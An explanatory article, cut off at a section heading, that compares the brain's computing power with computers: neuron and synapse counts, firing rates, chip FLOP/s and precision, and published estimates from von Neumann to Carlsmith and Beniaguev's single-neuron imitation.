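# Comparing the human brain's processing power with that of computers

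## Neurons, synapses and floating-point operations

Scientists and engineers usually state the human brain's processing power as the number of elementary operations per second that a computer would have to carry out to do what the brain does. They have published such estimates since the 1950s, and some of them, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, wanted to forecast when machines would match people. The estimates differ by a factor of ten billion or more.

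In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann assumed 10^10 nerve cells, each taking in about 14 distinct impressions per second, and estimated that the brain handles roughly 10^11 bits per second. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard reached 10^21 operations per second by treating proteins, rather than cells, as the brain's processors. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark suggested 10^15, multiplying 10^11 nerve cells by 10^4 connections each and one signal per second. The best-known review of the subject, Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), collected these and some thirty other estimates for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He adds that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

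People who estimate the brain's processing power mostly agree about the arithmetic but differ over which parts of the brain to count and how much computing to credit to each. Readers need some vocabulary from neuroscience and computing to follow the dispute.

### How a signal crosses from one neuron to the next

A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branching extensions called dendrites grow out of its main body, the soma, and receive most of the signals from other neurons. A single long fibre, the axon, carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each branch stops just short of another cell, usually at one of its dendrites, forming a junction called a synapse.

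Suppose the axon of neuron A ends on a dendrite of neuron B. Pumps in A's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms such as sodium and potassium different inside and outside the cell, and the difference produces a voltage across the membrane. Signals from other cells push this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage makes a brief jump, called a spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second.

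The spike runs down A's axon to the synapse. There it opens further channels that let in calcium, which can make small sacs in the axon's tip release a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the gap. Whether a spike triggers a release is partly chance, with a probability below one in ten at some release sites and above nine in ten at others. The released molecules drift across the gap and bind to receptors on B, which opens channels in B's membrane and slightly raises or lowers B's voltage at that spot.

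The expected size of this push is the synaptic weight. Suppose B is 15 millivolts below its threshold and a spike from A raises B's voltage by half a millivolt. About thirty such pushes must then arrive close together before B fires. Other synapses are inhibitory and lower B's voltage. Weights also change with the past activity of the two cells, and most neuroscientists think these changes underlie learning and memory.

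A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Most estimates of the brain's computation start from the number of synaptic events per second, which depends on the number of synapses and on the firing rate, the average number of spikes a neuron produces per second, measured in hertz (Hz). Some neurons can exceed 100 Hz, but recordings from living brains mostly fall between 0.01 and 10 Hz. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical baseline of 0.5 to 4 Hz for the human cortex and hippocampus. If neuron B has 5,000 synapses and the neurons that feed them fire once per second on average, B receives 5,000 synaptic events per second, regardless of how often B itself fires.

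Brain cells also signal in other ways. Some chemicals act on whole groups of neurons at once, some neurons pass current directly to their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells called glia may contribute too. Most estimates leave these processes out. Carlsmith finds it plausible that including them would add little to the total, even if the brain needs them.

### The whole brain in numbers

The usual estimate for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. It comes from a 2009 study by Azevedo and colleagues, who dissolved brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei that carry a protein typical of neurons. They found an average of 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, showed that this figure is based on only four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. He reconstructed the four counts from the published summary,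 roughly 79, 80, 90 and 95 billion, and calculated a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion for the average. Another group used the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely could not explain the gap. The women's brains were lighter on average, but among those five, heavier brains did not have more neurons.

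The data therefore support a range of about 61 to 99 billion neurons. The width of this range hardly matters for estimates to the nearest power of ten, since the top is only 1.6 times the bottom.

The synapse count matters more than the neuron count. Neuroscientists commonly put it at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Multiplying by 86 billion neurons gives 8.6 × 10^13 to 8.6 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain, or roughly 10^14 to 10^15, so any estimate based on this count has a tenfold uncertainty. Only an electron microscope shows synapses clearly, and the most precise figure, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers just the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain.

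The brain runs on about 20 watts. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, it needs some 400 kilocalories a day, which is 1.67 million joules over 86,400 seconds, or 19 watts. Oxygen use gives a similar figure. A resting adult consumes about 250 millilitres of oxygen per minute, and the review *Synapses* attributes 49 of them to the brain, a fifth of the total, although the brain is only a fiftieth of the body's weight. The body gets roughly 20 joules from each millilitre, so the brain uses about 16 watts. Both results fall within the range of 15 to 25 watts in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*.

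### How computer speed is counted

Computers handle most fractional or very large numbers in floating point, a form like scientific notation in which significant digits are multiplied by a power of a fixed base, as in 6.02 × 10^23. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. A teraflop is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18. One unit of an artificial neural network, the kind of software behind current AI, multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the products. With 1,000 inputs that takes about 2,000 FLOPs, and repeating it a hundred times a second takes 200,000 FLOP/s. To apply this measure to the brain, Carlsmith assumes only that some number of FLOP/s would be enough for the brain's tasks, not that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.

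A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) used to store each number. With 64 bits, the standard in scientific computing, pi becomes 3.141592653589793. With 16 bits it becomes 3.1406, and one common 8-bit format rounds it to 3.25. Shorter numbers take less work to multiply and move, so a chip can process more of them per second. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, rates its Rubin processor at 33 teraflops with 64-bit numbers, 130 teraflops with 32-bit, 4 petaflops with 16-bit and 17.5 petaflops with 8-bit. A job that needs 10^15 FLOP/s (1 petaflop) would therefore need about thirty of these chips at 64 bits, but only about a seventeenth of one chip at 8 bits.

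As a simple rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. AMD's MI355X follows this rule between 64 and 32 bits, going from 78.6 to 157.3 teraflops, and between 16 and 8 bits, going from 2.5 to 5.0 petaflops. Between 32 and 16 bits its speed rises sixteenfold, because the designers gave most of the chip's arithmetic circuits to the low-precision work that neural networks tolerate. Low precision is probably also the fairer basis for comparison with the brain. Most of the studies that Carlsmith cites estimate that a synapse holds a few bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

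The makers' figures are peak speeds, which a machine would reach only if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Its sustained speed on a real program can be far lower. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place in the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking in June 2026 and still held it in November (TOP500, 2026). Its peak is 2.736 exaflops at 64 bits. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives two sustained speeds. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflops, or 80% of peak, when solving one very large system of linear equations. It reached only 0.022 exaflops, less than 1% of peak, on a test that resembles scientific programs that fetch a lot of scattered data. The machine draws 42.2 megawatts, about as much power as two million brains.

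The slow result on the second test is largely due to memory, which limits a computer in two ways. One limit is capacity, the amount of data the machine can hold close to its arithmetic units. A Rubin chip holds 288 gigabytes. At one byte (8 bits) per synaptic weight, 10^14 synapses take up 100 terabytes, which would fill 347 such chips, and 10^15 synapses would fill almost 3,500. A single Rubin performs seventeen times 10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, but it can hold the weights of less than a third of one percent of the brain's synapses, even on the low count.

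The other limit is bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units. Rubin's is 19.2 terabytes per second, enough to read its whole memory about 67 times a second. If a program needs a new one-byte number from memory for every operation, the chip can perform only 19.2 trillion operations per second, about a tenth of one percent of its 8-bit peak. AI programs avoid much of this loss by using each number many times after fetching it.

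In a brain, the synapse that stores a weight also applies it. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone made this point to Carlsmith and added that computers that separate memory from arithmetic may incur considerable overhead when they imitate a brain. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than peak computing speed, by 1.6-fold every two years compared with roughly threefold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In his estimates, Carlsmith assumes ample memory and fast communication and counts only arithmetic, so a computer that reaches his FLOP/s figure may still be unable to do the brain's work.

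### Four methods of estimation

Carlsmith sorts the published estimates into four groups by method. In the mechanistic method, researchers count the brain's parts, chiefly synapses and neurons, and assign a number of operations to each. In the functional method, they estimate the computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the nervous system, such as the retina, and scale that up to the whole brain. In the limit method, they calculate an upper bound on the brain's computation from its power use and the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. In the communication method, they compare signal traffic inside the brain with traffic inside computers of known speed.

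A number of FLOP/s that is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, may be far more than the task requires. Carlsmith compares this to an old bridge made of 100,000 bricks, which shows that 100,000 bricks are enough but not how few would be. Saying that a computer equals the brain is a different claim, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies how they are equal.

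## Counting the signals that cross synapses

The commonest estimate of the brain's processing power starts from the number of synaptic events per second and assigns some arithmetic to each event. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 roadmap for emulating whole brains from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this multiplication as the most common approach in the literature. It takes three inputs:

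FLOP/s = number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event

The first two inputs give the number of synaptic events per second, and the third turns events into arithmetic.

Carlsmith justifies counting signals between cells on the grounds that the chemistry inside a cell can affect speech or movement only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced every cell's signalling would therefore be enough to do the brain's work, even if it left out most of what goes on inside the cells. Most of these signals cross at synapses, and each neuron has thousands of synapses.

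Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and that each spike arriving at a synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP to process. Multiplying the low ends gives 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ends gives 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. In the middle, 3 × 10^14 synapses receiving 0.3 spikes per second each would handle about 10^14 signals per second. At 10 FLOP per signal, that is about 10^15 FLOP/s, or one petaflop.

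The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand, but reaching either one requires all three inputs to be at the same extreme. If each input is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the three vary independently, the product has a five in six chance of falling between 10^14 and 10^16. This narrower range is useful only if the three input ranges are right, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

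### The published versions

Von Neumann's 1958 estimate was an early version of the formula that counted impressions per neuron instead of per synapse. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second. The chip designer Carver Mead (1990) and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996) used the same rate with very different synapse counts. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, assumed 100 signals per second, each carrying 5 bits, while Kurzweil (1999) assumed 200 calculations per second per connection.

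Two later versions include more biological detail. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) allowed 50 FLOP for each event, and Martins and colleagues (2012) added up separate estimates for different types of neuron in different regions of the brain. Tegmark's 2017 version returned to the simple multiplication. The table lists the inputs, most of which Carlsmith collected.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Synaptic events per second | Credit per event | Published result |
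|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1958 | not used (10^10 neurons) | 14 impressions per neuron | not used | 1 bit per impression | about 10^11 bits/s |
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 operations/s |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 10^17 | 1 "complex operation" | 10^16 operations/s |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 10^14 | 1 bit | 10^14 bits/s, or about 10^12 FLOP/s |
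| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 | 5 bits | 10^17 operations/s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 calculations/s |
| Sarpeshkar, 2010 | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 50 FLOP | at least 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Martins and colleagues, 2012 | by cell type | by cell type | 4.3 × 10^15 | about 13 bits | 5.5 × 10^16 bits/s |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP/s |
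| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 0.1 to 1 | 10^13 to 10^15 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |

Among the earlier estimates that state a synapse count, the counts differ by a factor of a thousand and the firing rates by a factor of 200. The amount credited to each event varies much less, and most authors set it at one unit. Bostrom's inputs, for example, multiply to 2.5 × 10^17, which is 250 times Tegmark's result. His firing rate is 100 times higher and he credits each event with 5 bits rather than one, but his synapse count is half as large. Sarpeshkar is the exception. He and Tegmark agree on roughly 10^15 events per second, but his result is 60 times higher, almost entirely because he credits each event with 50 FLOP.

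Estimates can also agree by accident. Merkle's and Kurzweil's differ by less than a factor of two, although Kurzweil assumes a tenth as many synapses and twenty times the firing rate. Mead's inputs multiply to 10^17, ten times his published result, and Carlsmith suspects a mistake. A count of 10^15 synapses would give Mead's published result and fall within the usual range.

Bits and operations are different units, and the estimates convert between them differently. Freitas divided his 10^14 bits per second by 64, the number of bits supercomputers of his day used to store a number, and got about one teraflop. Bostrom counted each bit as one operation. With Freitas's conversion, Bostrom's inputs would give about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly sixty times less than at one operation per bit.

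### Counting synapses in tissue samples

Synapses are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. They count the synapses in small samples of tissue, calculate the number per cubic millimetre, and multiply by the volume of the region. Human samples usually come from people who have died, and synapses start to decay shortly after death. Carlsmith cites this decay as the main obstacle to an accurate count.

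The figure of 164 trillion for the neocortex comes from such samples. For the whole brain, most authors multiply the number of neurons by the textbook average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. This is risky because the number of synapses varies so much between neurons. The cerebral cortex has some 10 to 20 billion neurons, so 164 trillion synapses come to roughly 8,000 to 16,000 per neuron. But about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the skull, and most of those are tiny granule cells that receive only a handful of synapses each. Multiplying 86 billion neurons by 10,000 therefore assigns each granule cell as many synapses as a large cortical neuron.

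This makes the lower half of the range from 10^14 to 10^15 more plausible than the upper half. Two other estimates support this: Sarpeshkar used 240 trillion synapses, and the research group AI Impacts suggests 180 to 320 trillion. If AI Impacts is right, the synapse count adds less than a factor of two to the uncertainty in the final estimate, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the firing rate and the FLOP per event.

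### Measuring how often neurons fire

The most direct way to measure a firing rate is to put an electrode into a living brain and count spikes. Carlsmith looked at one review of such recordings, and nearly all the rates he found there for rat neurons were below 10 per second. The experts he interviewed tended to assume averages of 1 to 10 per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador used 1, and Konrad Kording suggested roughly 10.

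Recordings probably overstate the average firing rate. An electrode outside the cells detects a neuron only when it fires, so researchers may miss neurons that stay quiet throughout the session. Shoham and colleagues (2005) argued that recordings overlook large numbers of such cells, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. If an electrode picks up ten neurons that each fire five times per second and misses ninety silent ones nearby, the researcher would report an average of 5 spikes per second, but the true average for the hundred cells is 0.5. The bias does not apply everywhere. Shoham and colleagues also point out that some cells, including the large Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are reliably active.

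The brain's energy use provides a check on average firing rates that does not depend on which cells an electrode happens to find. A cell uses energy to pump back the charged atoms that cross its membrane during a spike, and more energy is used at every synapse the spike reaches. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie (2003) estimated how much energy a spike uses in the human cortex and how much of the cortex's energy is left for spiking after the cells' resting needs are met. He concluded that the cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. When he chose input values that all tended to lower the estimated energy per spike, the result was still no more than 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

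Carlsmith gives these energy figures the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. AI Impacts' best guess is 0.1 to 2. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies this rate by its synapse counts to get a total of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 signals per second, which is within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15.

Some evidence suggests higher firing rates. Zanichelli and colleagues' baseline for the human cortex and hippocampus goes up to 4 spikes per second, which would quadruple the top of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith thinks 10 is possible, though Lennie's estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to a hundred. A rate of 10 would raise the upper estimate to 10^18 FLOP/s.

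Rates of 100 or 200 look much too high. If neurons averaged about 13 spikes per second, the cortex alone would need more energy than the whole body uses, and 100 is nearly eight times that rate. The older authors probably mistook a neuron's top speed for its average. Some human neurons can exceed 300 spikes per second for short periods. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil derived his figure from a reset time of five milliseconds, the pause a neuron needs before it can fire again, which allows 200 spikes per second. That is a peak rate, like a computer's peak speed, but the formula needs the sustained rate. Bostrom conceded in a note that his inputs, apart from the time resolution, looked too high.

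Merkle tried to count synaptic events without using a firing rate. A nerve impulse in an insulated axon jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which the cell must then recharge. Merkle put the capacitance of that stretch (its ability to hold charge) at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts. Half the capacitance times the square of the voltage gives about 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump. He assumed the brain uses 10 watts for useful work, which is enough for 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

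Merkle's next step, converting jumps into synaptic events, is the weak one. A person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, long enough for a signal to pass through at most 100 synapses in sequence, over roughly 100 millimetres. He concluded that there is one synapse per millimetre and therefore one event per jump. But the number of synapses in a chain does not determine how many synapses a branching axon feeds along the way. If an axon feeds ten in each millimetre, the same energy supports ten times as many events. Merkle's spacing argument therefore does not justify his confidence that 2 × 10^15 was an upper bound unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

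The simple formula also leaves out an interaction between firing rate and synapse count. A spike that reaches more synapses uses more energy, so a brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron can probably sustain fewer spikes than one with 1,000. Carlsmith notes that the high synapse count may therefore be incompatible with the higher firing rates, which would make the top of his range less likely.

The other interaction could raise the total. The formula uses a plain average of firing rates, but a spike causes more events when its neuron has more outgoing synapses. For example, if one neuron fires twice per second and feeds 9,000 synapses, and another never fires and feeds 1,000, the synapses receive 18,000 events per second. The formula would give 10,000, because it applies the average rate of one spike per second to all 10,000 synapses. Martins and colleagues reduced this problem by treating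 each type of neuron separately, and they arrived at 4.3 × 10^15 events per second, about four times the top of Carlsmith's range.

### The arithmetic in one synaptic event

Modeling a synaptic event can take as little as one addition. When a spike arrives, the program adds the synaptic weight to a running total that represents the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either happens or does not. Artificial neural networks multiply each weight by a number that usually corresponds to a firing rate, which a real neuron needs several spikes to convey. Two FLOP per connection in such a network may therefore correspond to fewer than two FLOP per spike in a brain. This reasoning gives the lower end of Carlsmith's estimate.

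The upper end of 100 FLOP allows for details that a single addition ignores, such as timing. A spike's push on the receiving neuron's voltage lasts a while because the channels it opens take time to close. Sarpeshkar models the push as a curve that lasts about 20 milliseconds and budgets 40 FLOP for it. The curve's shape matters because a neuron fires when enough pushes overlap. Still, two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the curve with little computation or leave it out.

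Another detail is that a spike releases neurotransmitter only some of the time, at random. Carlsmith doubts that this adds much to the computation needed, because a computer can draw random numbers easily and many successful network models do not include this randomness. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter partly disagreed, telling Carlsmith that researchers do not yet know whether the brain manipulates the release probability in more complex ways.

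The estimate also assumes that an idle synapse needs no computation. Most simulated synapses are idle nearly all the time, and a program that computes only when a spike arrives can skip them. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, a thousand to ten thousand times the number of spikes arriving at synapses. Carlsmith regards the extra updates as an engineering problem, not something the brain's abilities depend on. If he is wrong, and important changes take place at synapses between spikes, his upper estimate could be too low by a few powers of ten.

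Carlsmith expects signals that bypass synapses to add little, mainly because they tend to be slower or rarer than synaptic events. A neuron may need several hundred spikes to release one packet of neuropeptides, signalling molecules that spread through the space between cells, and each packet tends to reach a group of cells. Glial cells are about as numerous as neurons, but most of their known signals take seconds. Carlsmith notes that slowness is only a clue, since a slow process could still involve a lot of computation.

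### The cost of learning

To match the brain's abilities, a machine must be able to learn, so the estimate of processing power has to include updating synaptic weights as well as using them.

Some forms of learning, such as replacing synapses, happen too rarely to add much to the estimate. In adult mice, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that carry synapses, disappear and regrow over two weeks. If the human brain replaced 5% of 10^15 synapses in that time, it would replace about 40 million per second, compared with about 10^14 synaptic events per second. Even if each replacement took a million FLOP, the total would be 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

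Existing synapses change strength much more often, and neuroscientists do not agree on the rule that governs these changes. In the classic family of rules, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the recent activity of the two cells it connects. Carlsmith estimates that each update takes 3 to 5 FLOP under these rules.

Engineers train artificial networks with gradient descent, which works out how a small change in each weight would affect the network's errors. That takes a second pass through the network, from output back to input, with about as much computation as the first, so learning roughly doubles the total. Researchers have long disputed whether anything like this happens in the brain, but three of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed favoured estimates of about this size.

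Benna and Fusi (2016) propose a model that needs more computation. It describes each synapse with several linked variables, some quick to change and others slow, so that new memories do not wipe out old ones. Carlsmith guesses, with little confidence, that this would multiply the computation required by 2 to 30. When Kaplanis and colleagues (2018) tried the idea in an artificial network, they added 30 variables to each synapse, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

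Energy use also suggests that learning adds a modest amount of computation. Lennie attributed more than half of the neocortex's energy to ordinary signalling and to keeping neurons ready for it, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the computation needed for signalling alone. Carlsmith offers this only as a naive calculation, since a process that uses little energy in a cell may take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

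Carlsmith concludes from this that learning probably fits within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per event. Sarpeshkar's lower bound of 50 FLOP (40 for the curve and 10 for learning) is towards the upper end of that range. Still, Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the calculation. Kording, for instance, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane, as well as its synapses. Because there are far more channels than synapses, a budget that scaled with them would be much larger.

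### A shared assumption

Seven of the nine earlier estimates in the table lie between 10^15 and 10^17, but Carlsmith warns against taking this agreement as evidence that they are close to the truth. Nearly all of them multiply the number of synapses by the firing rate and assume a small amount of computation per event, so if that approach is wrong, they could agree with one another and still be poor guides.

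Many of the inputs also have a common origin. Merkle took his firing rate from the 1985 edition of *Principles of Neural Science*, a standard textbook, and Carlsmith quotes the 2013 edition for his synapse count. Later estimates also draw on earlier ones. Sharma's *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) expresses the world's computing capacity in human brains, using a range of 10^15 to 10^17 for a brain's processing rate, with a central value of 10^16. One of the two sources he cites is the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom, so his figure adds little evidence beyond theirs.

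The agreement also ends when authors count something else. The estimates surveyed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* range from 10^12 to 10^28, and the highest treats microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, as the brain's processors. AI Impacts says that some of the estimates do not look credible, and few neuroscientists would defend the microtubule one. A smaller change can also shift the result a lot. In 1999 Kurzweil counted each synaptic event as one calculation. In 2005 he allowed a thousand, to cover the interactions between signals inside a neuron's dendrites, and his upper estimate rose to 10^19.

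## How much computing a single neuron does

Most people who reach very high estimates of the brain's computing power count the computation inside each neuron, as Kurzweil did in 2005. The synapse formula counts operations for each arriving signal, on the assumption that the receiving neuron does little more than add the signals up. But the neuron also has to combine thousands of inputs, spread over its dendrites and over time, to determine whether it fires. Estimates of the arithmetic this takes range from about 100 to 10^13 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^13 to 10^24 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

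In most simulations, deciding when neurons fire takes roughly as many updates as processing the spikes that arrive at synapses. Synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, but an average synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, while the simulations recompute every neuron's state at each time step, often a thousand or more times per second.

### The cost of common neuron models

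The neuron models that need the least computation are point neurons, which add up all the inputs as if they arrived at one spot. In the integrate-and-fire version, each input raises or lowers a single voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the model fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, estimated that such models take 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond of simulated time, or 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s.

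The simplest integrate-and-fire model does not reproduce some ordinary behaviour, such as the way many cortical cells fire quickly when a steady input begins and then slow down. Izhikevich's model, which has two equations, reproduces this and most other known firing patterns and needs 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond. For the whole brain that comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as the middle of Carlsmith's range for synapses.

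The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, describe the channels that produce a spike:

C × dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

V is the membrane voltage, C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the incoming current. The three subtracted terms are currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the largest conductance that type of channel can have, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each has its own differential equation, which depends on V.

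A computer has to solve these four linked equations in small time steps. Izhikevich counted about 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond, which is 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is nearly a hundred times as much computation as his own model needs. Even so, the basic Hodgkin-Huxley model also ignores where on the cell an input lands.

Compartmental models represent the cell's shape by dividing the dendrites into many short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and computing the current between neighbouring segments. The most detailed ones need thousands of coupled equations. Carlsmith guesses that one such model, published by Hay and colleagues in 2011, needs 10^13 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^24 for a whole brain of such neurons, though he marks the figure with question marks.

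All these estimates depend on how often the program recalculates. Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly only with steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, which would take a thousand times as much computing as one-millisecond steps. But Chris Eliasmith uses one-millisecond steps in simulated networks that recognise written digits. A program might also not need to recalculate at every step. Sarpeshkar counted 1,200 FLOP, enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for a millisecond, only when a neuron fires. On that basis, 10^11 neurons firing once per second would need about 10^14 FLOP/s instead of 10^17.

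### Computation in the dendrites

In a real neuron, the effect of an input depends on other activity nearby. Two signals that reach the same stretch of dendrite at the same time can have a combined effect larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Some dendrites also contain channels that let them produce their own spikes. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from dendrites in living animals and found five times as many spikes there as in the cell body during deep sleep, and ten times as many during exploration. These spikes probably do something useful, because spikes use a lot of energy.

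Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on Carlsmith's review and now heads the AI company Anthropic, argued that the tree shape of dendrites limits how much computing they can add. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP each, and then applies one nonlinear function, at 10 FLOP, to decide its output. It uses 1,010 FLOP. If ten dendritic branches instead each add up 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear function, and the cell body combines the ten results in the same way, the neuron can do more but uses only 1,120 FLOP. The tree can have no more branch points than inputs, so even the most elaborate version would need about eleven times as many FLOP as the point neuron.

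The argument is weaker when compared with an estimate that counts only the computation triggered by spikes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second handles about one event per millisecond, or 1 FLOP per millisecond on the simplest count. If a hundred branches each apply a nonlinear function every millisecond, the total rises at least a hundredfold. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted accepted Amodei's argument, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not.

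Studies of dendrite models suggest that adding a few units greatly improves predictions of a neuron's firing. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) used small networks to predict the firing of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell type of the cortex. A single-layer network explained 82% of the variation, and a two-layer network explained 94%. However, the networks predicted overall firing in response to patterns of input, which is easier than predicting when each spike occurs.

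### Imitating one cortical neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, attempted that harder task in 2021. Their study is also the first chapter of Beniaguev's 2023 thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. They took Hay's compartmental model of a large pyramidal neuron from the rat cortex, fed it random spikes at synapses all over its dendrites, and recorded its output for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what its voltage would be. They used the size of the smallest network that succeeded to measure the neuron's complexity.

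They first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, which a network with a single hidden unit imitated almost perfectly. The pyramidal neuron was far harder to imitate. The first network to meet their standard had seven layers of 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its score for predicting spikes was 0.9911, which means that it would give a random millisecond with a spike a higher probability than a random millisecond without a spike 99.11% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. The team trained 75 networks on this version of the neuron, and those that reached 0.991 had five to eight layers.

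Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which is found at excitatory synapses. Its channel opens fully only when neurotransmitter has arrived and nearby inputs have already raised the local voltage, and it stays active for tens of milliseconds. The effect of each input therefore depends on its neighbours and on the recent past. When the team removed the NMDA current and raised the input rate to compensate, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units modelled the simplified neuron as well as the seven-layer network had modelled the full one.

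Carlsmith worked out how much computation the seven-layer network takes, and Beniaguev told him the result looked about right. The first layer combines 1,278 input channels, a 35-millisecond window and 128 output channels, which takes 5.7 million multiplications and as many additions. The other six layers together take 3.4 million more of each. The total is roughly 10 million pairs of operations per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

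That multiplication treats every neuron as a large cortical pyramidal cell, although most of the brain's neurons are the small granule cells of the cerebellum. Counting only the 10 to 20 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex lowers the figure to between 2 × 10^20 and 4 × 10^20. The estimate could also be too low for some cells, since a human cortical neuron has several times more synapses than the model has inputs.

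More importantly, the size of the network is an upper bound on the computing needed to imitate the neuron. Beniaguev and his co-authors note that a smaller network might do equally well and that their training might have missed it. They tried only two types of network. Carlsmith adds that a system can be hard to predict without doing useful computing, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict.

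### Smaller imitations

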